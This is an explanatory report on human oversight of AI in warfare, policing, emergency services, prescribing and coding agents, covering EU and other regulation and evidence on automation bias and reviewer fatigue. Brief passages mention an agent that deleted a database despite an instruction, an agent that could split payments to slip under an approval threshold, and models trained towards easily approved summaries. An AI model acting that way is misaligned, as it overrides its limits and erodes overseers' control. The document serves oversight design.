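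Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. But AI, Schneider said, makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. One remedy would be to label any conclusion that an AI system reached and attach the original material. A second analyst could then read that material before seeing the AI's answer.

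The cancellation reached the boarding teams in time, but the published accounts do not explain why officials looked again. A routine check may have prompted them, or one sceptical person. The difference matters because, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

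The story rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. In one source's judgement, the episode "almost started a war". An armed boarding would have been a grave diplomatic incident, but how China would have responded is unknown.

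### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on the same block as buildings used by Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy, which Just Security, a legal journal, describes as a lawful military target.

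Press reports, mostly citing unnamed officials, agree that the error began with old information. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base. The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the target database. There were later chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, officials ignored repeated warnings in the military's own target development software to recheck old intelligence, for the sake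 of "expediency".

Bloomberg's account also includes AI among the causes. Its sources said an unreleased Pentagon review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. The AI was the Maven Smart System, a platform built with the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps the military choose targets.

Palantir denies that its software was responsible, saying there is no evidence it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) supports that position. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame, and that the building was a fixed target on a list the military had long kept. The Pentagon could settle some of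 this by publishing its review, but it had not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame.

On these accounts, AI did not cause the original error, because the outdated record existed before Maven used it. They disagree on whether AI passed the error on or was incidental. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI moved the faulty intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed, with fewer opportunities to verify it. If Albergotti's sources are right, officers might have struck the same building from the same list without AI. Neither version is proven, but the reported finding of over-reliance makes it more likely that AI passed the error on.

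The workload gives some idea of how that could happen. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. If a proper check took an analyst two hours (a hypothetical figure), checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or 250 analysts working an eight-hour shift. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding language models raised Maven's capacity from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Checking 5,000 targets a day would require 1,250 analysts.

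However, buildings do not move, so planners can check them months before a war. The pace on the day is therefore a weak excuse for relying on a record that was years out of date. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. This is sensible, but officials had reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings and could bypass new ones. A block that kept a target off the strike list until a named person had recorded a fresh check would be harder to ignore. Supporters of Maven also argue that it makes targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for that claim, though a rise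 in deaths after the military introduced AI would not by itself show that AI caused it.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

Police use facial recognition mainly to search a database for faces that resemble a suspect in a photograph, or to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. In both cases the software calculates how similar two faces are. A high similarity score is a reason to investigate but does not prove identity.

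In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. It found that officers could probably have ruled out most of them through basic police work, such as checking alibis. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always disclose that they used the technology. The count also excludes cases reported later, such as that of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested even though he was much taller and heavier than the man the victim described, as the New York Times reported in August 2025.

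The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020 shows how a human check can seem independent of the software when it isn't. Software matched a blurred image of a shoplifter to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Police then put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft picked him out. The software had matched Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing his photograph with the video was likely to make the same mistake. A phone record or a receipt could have contradicted the match. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest people solely on facial recognition results, or on a line-up that follows directly from them.

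In such cases, AI misidentified someone and investigators then made an arrest based on the error. Comparable figures for Britain are hard to find. In *Protecting the public from ‘lawless AI’*, Green describes a man whom South Wales Police stopped, questioned and briefly detained after a false facial recognition match. Nobody publicly recorded the error. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the force's use of the technology was unlawful, partly because the police had not shown that it did not discriminate against women and ethnic minorities. Green adds that British police have used facial recognition in thousands of arrests since 2023. Without a public record of mistakes, no one can say what share of those arrests were wrong.

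### The European Union's two-person rule

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, a deployer may not act on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, usually by comparing them with a database, but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

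A wide exception lifts the rule for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. A false match is most likely to end in detention in these settings. The Act still forbids police who use the exception from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a remote biometric system. One officer's confirmation might formally satisfy that restriction, but it probably would not have helped Robert Williams.

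A second checker can catch more errors by looking at different evidence from the first. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one false match in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one false match in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But if both compare the same two photographs, the resemblance may mislead them both, and the joint error rate could stay close to one in five. The Act requires separate checks but not different evidence. A police force that wants the full benefit should have one person compare the faces and the other look for facts that could rule the suspect out, such as height or location.

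The rule would not have applied to the Baltimore County alert even in Europe, because the software was identifying an object, not a person. The AI Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its rules for high-risk systems, including this one, were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for biometric systems until as late as December 2027.

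### American and British military policy

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target, and the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive concerns weapons, so it sets no standard for checking a chatbot's claim about, for example, a ship's cargo.

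The Pentagon also has general principles for responsible AI, under which systems should be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel remain responsible for exercising appropriate judgement. Citing CNN's reporting, Schuler notes that in practice different military organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying information from AI. Meanwhile the Pentagon is pressing for speed, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force. The strategy extends AI support from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

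Britain's Ministry of Defence uses similar language in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or set limits on its operation beforehand. In the second case, nobody has to look at the individual target before the weapon strikes, so the check has to happen when commanders set the limits.

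Both policies are flexible because the time available for a decision varies. A ship's crew defending itself against incoming missiles may have only seconds, while planners choosing a building to bomb may have months. But neither phrase lists what a commander should verify. People appear to have made the decisions in the cases of the Chinese ship and the Minab school, so an inspector could find that a human exercised judgement without learning whether that judgement had a sound basis.

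### Is a human decision-maker enough?

Governments often present the human decision-maker as the main protection against AI errors in war. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating traces the appeal of this idea to people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. Keating argues that someone in Petrov's position may offer little protection if AI has already shaped what they believe.

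The ship incident is Keating's main example. The analyst and the commanders were all human, but they did not catch the false claim before aircraft were in the air. Keating attributes this to automation bias, which researchers have also found in experiments with chatbot users. He also cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Israel's military has disputed the magazine's account and says that its analysts verify targets independently.

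Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says in *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that even people who double-check an AI system's work are unlikely to catch every mistake. Khlaaf concludes that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation".

A reasonable reply to Keating is that these cases cannot show how often human checks fail. People did stop the boarding of the Chinese ship, and reviewers in Baltimore County cancelled the false alert in two minutes. Failures also make news more often than successes, and nobody has published a count of the false AI claims that analysts reject.

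These cases do show that a human decision-maker is not enough, which is all that Keating's argument requires. Petrov had information beyond the computer's warning. The warning showed only a handful of missiles, which made little sense as the start of a nuclear war, and ground radar did not confirm them. The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the underlying intelligence. In Minab, the 2019 note could have provided a similar check, but it was in a separate tool. A policy that requires human judgement should therefore also require that the person sees evidence from outside the AI system, has time to read it, and can reach the people who are about to act.

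## Deciding which AI decisions need a person, and in what role

People cannot review every AI decision as closely as they should review an armed boarding. An emergency call centre may receive thousands of calls a day, and software that balances an electricity grid may act several times a minute. Organisations therefore have to decide where a person's attention will prevent the most harm.

### Four roles for a person

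| Role | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision (in the loop) | Errors are serious or irreversible, and decisions are few and can wait | Work piles up, and busy reviewers approve without checking |
| Watch and intervene (on the loop) | Harm builds slowly enough for someone to stop it | The supervisor may notice too late |
| Review samples afterwards | Errors are minor or easy to correct, and decisions are numerous | Reviewers find an error only after it has affected someone |
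| Set goals and limits only | The system must act faster than people can | Nobody catches a harmful action that stays within the limits |

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose choosing the person's role by rating how much the AI influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be, given the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error in time. If both ratings are high, as with bank loans, a person should keep authority over the decision and use the AI only for advice. If the ratings are moderate, a person approves the AI's output. If they are low, as with booking patients' appointments, a person only needs to monitor the AI.

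The method is a reasonable start, but it doesn't account for how quickly some decisions must be made. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delays in emergencies, yet they would require human confirmation or strict human authority when a driverless car has to avoid a collision. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres every second, so it could crash before anyone understood what they were being asked to confirm. In such cases, people have to exercise oversight beforehand, by testing the brakes and setting a maximum speed.

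It often makes more sense to choose a human role for each of an AI system's actions than one role for the whole system. For example, a system in an ambulance control room might transcribe calls, rank them by urgency and recommend closing some without sending anyone. A supervisor could review a sample of transcripts each week, while dispatchers watch the ranking and move calls up when they disagree with it. But wrongly closing a call could kill someone, so a clinician should approve each closure.

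Checking only the calls that the system recommends closing also makes the workload manageable. If the control room receives 2,000 calls a day and each check takes three minutes, checking every call would take 100 hours of staff time a day. If the system recommends closing 5% of the calls, checking only those would take five hours.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act leaves the choice of role largely open. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (paragraph 1). Oversight should aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). It must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the developer can build the measures into the system, specify them for the deployer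 to carry out, or do both (paragraph 3).

Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do. The examples in the last column apply this list to the imaginary control room.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The clinician knows that it struggles with noisy calls and can see when its rankings suddenly change |
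| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The clinician remembers that a confident "not urgent" may be wrong |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The clinician knows whether "80%" means the chance of a heart attack or the accuracy of the transcript |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The clinician sends an ambulance despite the recommendation |
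| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The clinician switches off the ranking without losing any waiting calls |

Paragraph 5 adds the two-person check for biometric identification.

The developer has to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not require a person to approve every decision. Having a person only watch the system could comply, if that is enough for the risk. An inspector therefore has to ask why the developer and deployer chose a particular role for the person, as well as check whether the screen has a stop button.

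### What deployers must do

Article 14 mostly concerns the system's design. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the duties of the deployer, which must:

- follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system and, if using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay
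- report any serious incident immediately, first to the developer and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them
- cooperate with the authorities and, if it is a public body, refuse to use a system that is missing from the EU's database.

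Some of these duties are harder to meet than they look. A night-shift dispatcher who has to phone a manager before overriding the system lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. The duty to suspend a system is hard to carry out unless the control room can work without it. If an organisation keeps logs for only the minimum six months but audits its system once a year, half of the year's logs could be deleted before the audit.

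In 2026 the EU weakened a related duty in Article 4 on general staff training. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still requires the people who carry out oversight to be competent. Certain deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is seeking comments on a draft template for that assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

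### Which public-safety uses are high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. The main list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces, includes:

- AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity
- systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, fire or medical crews, or decide which emergency patients need care first
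- police systems that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will commit a crime or become a victim of one
- remote biometric identification, and several uses in migration and border control.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the borderline cases. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but companies and regulators are likely to rely on them.

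Some of the proposed boundaries are questionable. In the draft examples on the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page, software that scores a detained suspect's risk of reoffending is high-risk, but detectors of weapons, gunshots and unusual movements are not. Under these examples, Article 14 would probably not cover a gun detector like the one in Baltimore County, even though its alerts can bring armed police to a school.

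The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives AI that adjusts traffic lights as an example of a high-risk system. It excludes a system that warns grid controllers of a coming outage, partly because a false warning does not itself cause one. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which were the problem in Ohio in 2003. The examples are also inconsistent, since software that detects anomalies in grid data to support operators' decisions is listed as both high-risk and not high-risk.

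The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026. In July the EU amended the Act to state expressly that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission therefore has good reason to reconsider the outage example before it finishes the guidelines.

The European Commission also proposes to treat general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, as high-risk if the developer presents them as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the rules and points out that developers cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding human oversight alone. A deployer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for assessing witnesses may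 take on the developer's duties as well as its own.

### When the European rules apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The EU's reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

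| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list, including dispatch and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the rules start |

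The last row is a large exception. Once a developer has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market, it may keep selling the same model after the deadline. A private water company could therefore buy an AI safety component in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14, if its design had not changed significantly since before December 2027. Buyers can protect themselves by writing Article 14's requirements into the contract.

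These dates mostly do not apply to driverless cars, because the EU regulates vehicles and aircraft through separate safety laws. The EU is to add similar requirements to those laws later. The 2026 changes moved machinery into the same group, with equivalent rules due by August 2028.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, creating a general legal duty of human oversight well before the EU's will apply. The Act covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Businesses that provide such AI, or services that use it, must have people manage and supervise it. They must also manage its risks, protect users and keep records of what they have done.

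Korea's Act sets a less detailed duty than the EU's, because it does not list what a supervisor must be able to do. Its penalties are also much smaller. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Under the EU's Act, a company that breaches Article 26 could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

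Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, particularly irreversible ones such as deleting data or making payments. This is closer than either law to the action-by-action approach in the ambulance example. Organisations are not legally required to follow the framework, but laws such as those on data protection still apply to them.

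### Loosening oversight in stages in Utah

An organisation can also change a person's role as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 the American state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026):

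1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Physicians review decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. Physicians then check a weekly sample.

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This makes acne a sensible place to start, since most errors should be mild and patients can stop using a cream.

The number of patients a system has handled doesn't measure how well it has performed. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers find no serious errors in *n* independent cases, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3/*n*. Finding none in 100 patients would therefore be consistent with a rate of almost 3%, or up to 300 serious errors a year in a service with 10,000 patients a year. If reviewers still find none after 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%.

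Rare types of patients need separate attention. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, but if one patient in 50 is pregnant, the first 100 patients would include only about two who are. Utah could keep requiring a doctor's approval for such patients after relaxing the requirement for everyone else.

Each stage of the Utah pilot should have a minimum length as well as a minimum number of patients. In a press release, Nolla Health reported treating more than 50,000 patients in Norway within six months. The Utah pilot will probably grow more slowly, but at that pace it would treat its first 500 patients in less than two days, which is too soon for most side effects or complaints to appear.

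The weekly sample is the weakest check. Suppose that 1% of prescriptions contain a serious error and physicians examine 20 a week. The chance of finding at least one error each week is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so finding the first would take five or six weeks on average. If the service issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 55 patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription by then. Checking more of the difficult cases, and every case that leads to a complaint, would probably reveal the problem sooner than a random sample of the same size.

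These are the conditions that would justify each step, and the findings that should reverse it:

| Step | Evidence that should permit it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| From approval to later review | No dangerous choices in the first 100 cases, with physicians recording their own choice before seeing the AI's | A prescription that a physician would have blocked as dangerous |
| From reviewing every case to a weekly sample | A low error rate across all 500 cases, enough time for side effects to appear, and enough patients from higher-risk groups | An error rate above a limit set beforehand, a serious injury or a missed weekly review |

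Full approval should also return after a major change to the AI model, the list of drugs or the type of patient, because the earlier record comes from a different service. Utah should set the thresholds before each stage begins. Otherwise the company and the state, which both want the pilot to succeed, will have to decide how many errors are too many after seeing how many occurred.

Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic shows how much the details of human review matter. The pilot covers renewals of existing prescriptions for 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Published accounts differ on how physicians check the renewals. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first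 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, they check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. The second plan would provide much better evidence, because 250 renewals spread evenly over 191 drugs would be little more than one per drug.

Utah's medical board worried that the AI system would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied in April that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without "appropriate physician oversight" put patients at risk. The dispute is about how much oversight is appropriate. Patients who run out of medicine because they cannot get an appointment are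 also harmed, particularly in rural areas with few doctors. A fair test would compare the AI's errors with the errors and delays of the service that patients would otherwise receive.

### Limits in place of constant supervision

Both Utah pilots rely on limits as well as on physicians. Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. If those limits hold, nobody has to check whether the system has started a patient on a new drug, and a mistaken renewal lasts at most 90 days before a person or a system has to decide again.

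Organisations can restrict what a system may read, what it may change, how much it may spend, how often it may act and how long its access lasts. An agent that drafts replies to the public might need to read a case file but not edit it. The surrounding software should enforce these limits where the agent cannot change them, because an instruction alone did not prevent the database from being deleted.

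A limit on how fast the system can act also makes it possible to calculate the worst case:

maximum loss = actions per minute × maximum loss per action × intervention time in minutes

The payments agent in the earlier example took 12 minutes to stop. If it could make 20 transfers a minute of up to £500 each, it could lose £120,000 in that time. A company willing to risk only £30,000 would have to cut the rate to five transfers a minute, lower the maximum transfer to £125 or find a way to stop the agent within three minutes. The formula works only for losses that add up in this way. It does not work for an agent that could publish a hospital's patient records in a single action, so that agent should not have access to the records.

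A company can also combine limits with approval. The payments agent might make small transfers by itself but need a person's approval for anything above £500. The company would have to count related payments together, or the agent could avoid the check, perhaps unintentionally, by splitting a large transfer into several small ones.

Some harm will still occur within the limits. An AI system can choose the wrong cream from an approved list, and traffic software that may change signals only within a safe range can still send an ambulance into a jam. Strict limits can also prevent useful action in an emergency, when a water company might need to run its pumps outside their normal range. Someone on duty should have the authority to raise a limit temporarily, and the higher limit should expire automatically. Staff who find limits inconvenient will also ask for permanent increases, and these requests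 will be hard to refuse after a year without accidents. The organisation should treat each increase as a new stage and require the same standard of evidence that Utah should require before it lets the physicians step back.

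## Making the human check work

Limits reduce the number of decisions that need a person's approval, but they don't make the remaining approvals any more careful. A reviewer can be well-meaning and at their desk and still let a dangerous action through. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance on this problem in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, it gives four conditions for effective oversight:

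- The system gives the overseer a way to step in and override it.
- The overseer has the information needed to judge the system's decisions.
- The overseer has real authority to override them.
- The overseer intends to prevent harm, and isn't working towards some other goal.

### Authority, incentives and information

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. The rules allowed advisers to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to disagree. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

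Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme could reject its mistakes but were under pressure not to. The scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but managers set targets for how many to issue, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

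An overseer who lacks information can't simply rely on the AI system's explanations, because those can mislead too. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave an easily understood reason, the clinicians chose less accurately. An overseer therefore needs some information from outside the system, like the information officials had when they stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

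### Automation bias and distrust

Experience offers only limited protection against automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and veterans.

But people can also oversee a system badly when they distrust it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on this in the summer of 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already taken a test of arithmetic or trustworthiness, and the professionals'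 pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had scored on it.

The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One decided alone, one had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

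The two findings are compatible. The professionals often ignored the AI, but not particularly when it was biased, so their resistance did little to correct the bias. A warning about the flaw didn't solve the problem either. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

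The 55% figure won't carry over to a control room, because choosing between job applicants for a few euros is very different from dispatching an ambulance. But dispatchers probably lack feedback too, and one who never hears what happened to the callers can't learn which of the system's recommendations to distrust. When the Joint Research Centre published its report in January 2025, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommended giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

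### What happens when people approve all day

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence on fatigue, because each approval leaves a record. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026).

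Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for beginners, so they aren't necessarily careless. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop). *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reproduced by The Greek Courier, adds that the default settings required approval for every action, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their taste.

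Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands as they went. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

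An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943, hardly more than the automated check alone.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than an engineer in charge of a live system. And those who reached 50 requests may have been people who click quickly. But even if real engineers caught four times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

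The same company's data suggest that people pay more attention when they have something worth judging. Users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but a plan gives the reviewer a purpose to assess, which repeated requests to run routine commands do not.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

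Yu and colleagues think habit and workload explain this best, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, approving more of their work was reasonable. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the same change in behaviour, but it used the same reviews, so it isn't independent evidence. It also tried to detect habituation from the wording of reviewers' comments, with mixed results. Organisations can't yet rely on software to detect from reviewers' comments that they have stopped paying attention.

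### Do people lose the skill to check?

An overseer who can no longer do the task unaided will struggle to notice when the AI does it badly, and can't take over if it fails. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 highly experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths.

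The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

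The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, other changes over time and differences between patients could explain the result. The review found no other study with direct evidence that AI had eroded clinicians' skills.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a growth (polyp) of at least 5 millimetres:

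| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The AI helped the beginners while it was on, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their skill showed no significant change once it was turned off.

The two results conflict less than they seem. For experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by between 11% and 47%. A drop of 15% or 20% in the odds would fit both results, although the studies counted different growths. Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven. An organisation that depends on its staff to take over from an AI system should measure how well they work without it.

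### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", through both fatigue and skill loss. To oversee a system effectively, people must pay attention, understand what it is doing and know the task. They keep these abilities by using them, but have few chances to do so when an agent does most of the work. They are then least prepared for the rare failures that most need a human. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, when writing about industrial control rooms.

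Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk specific to AI that learns from human feedback. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains the next version on them, that version will produce more such summaries, which make careful review even less likely. This is a hypothesis, and the paper does not measure the effect in a working product.

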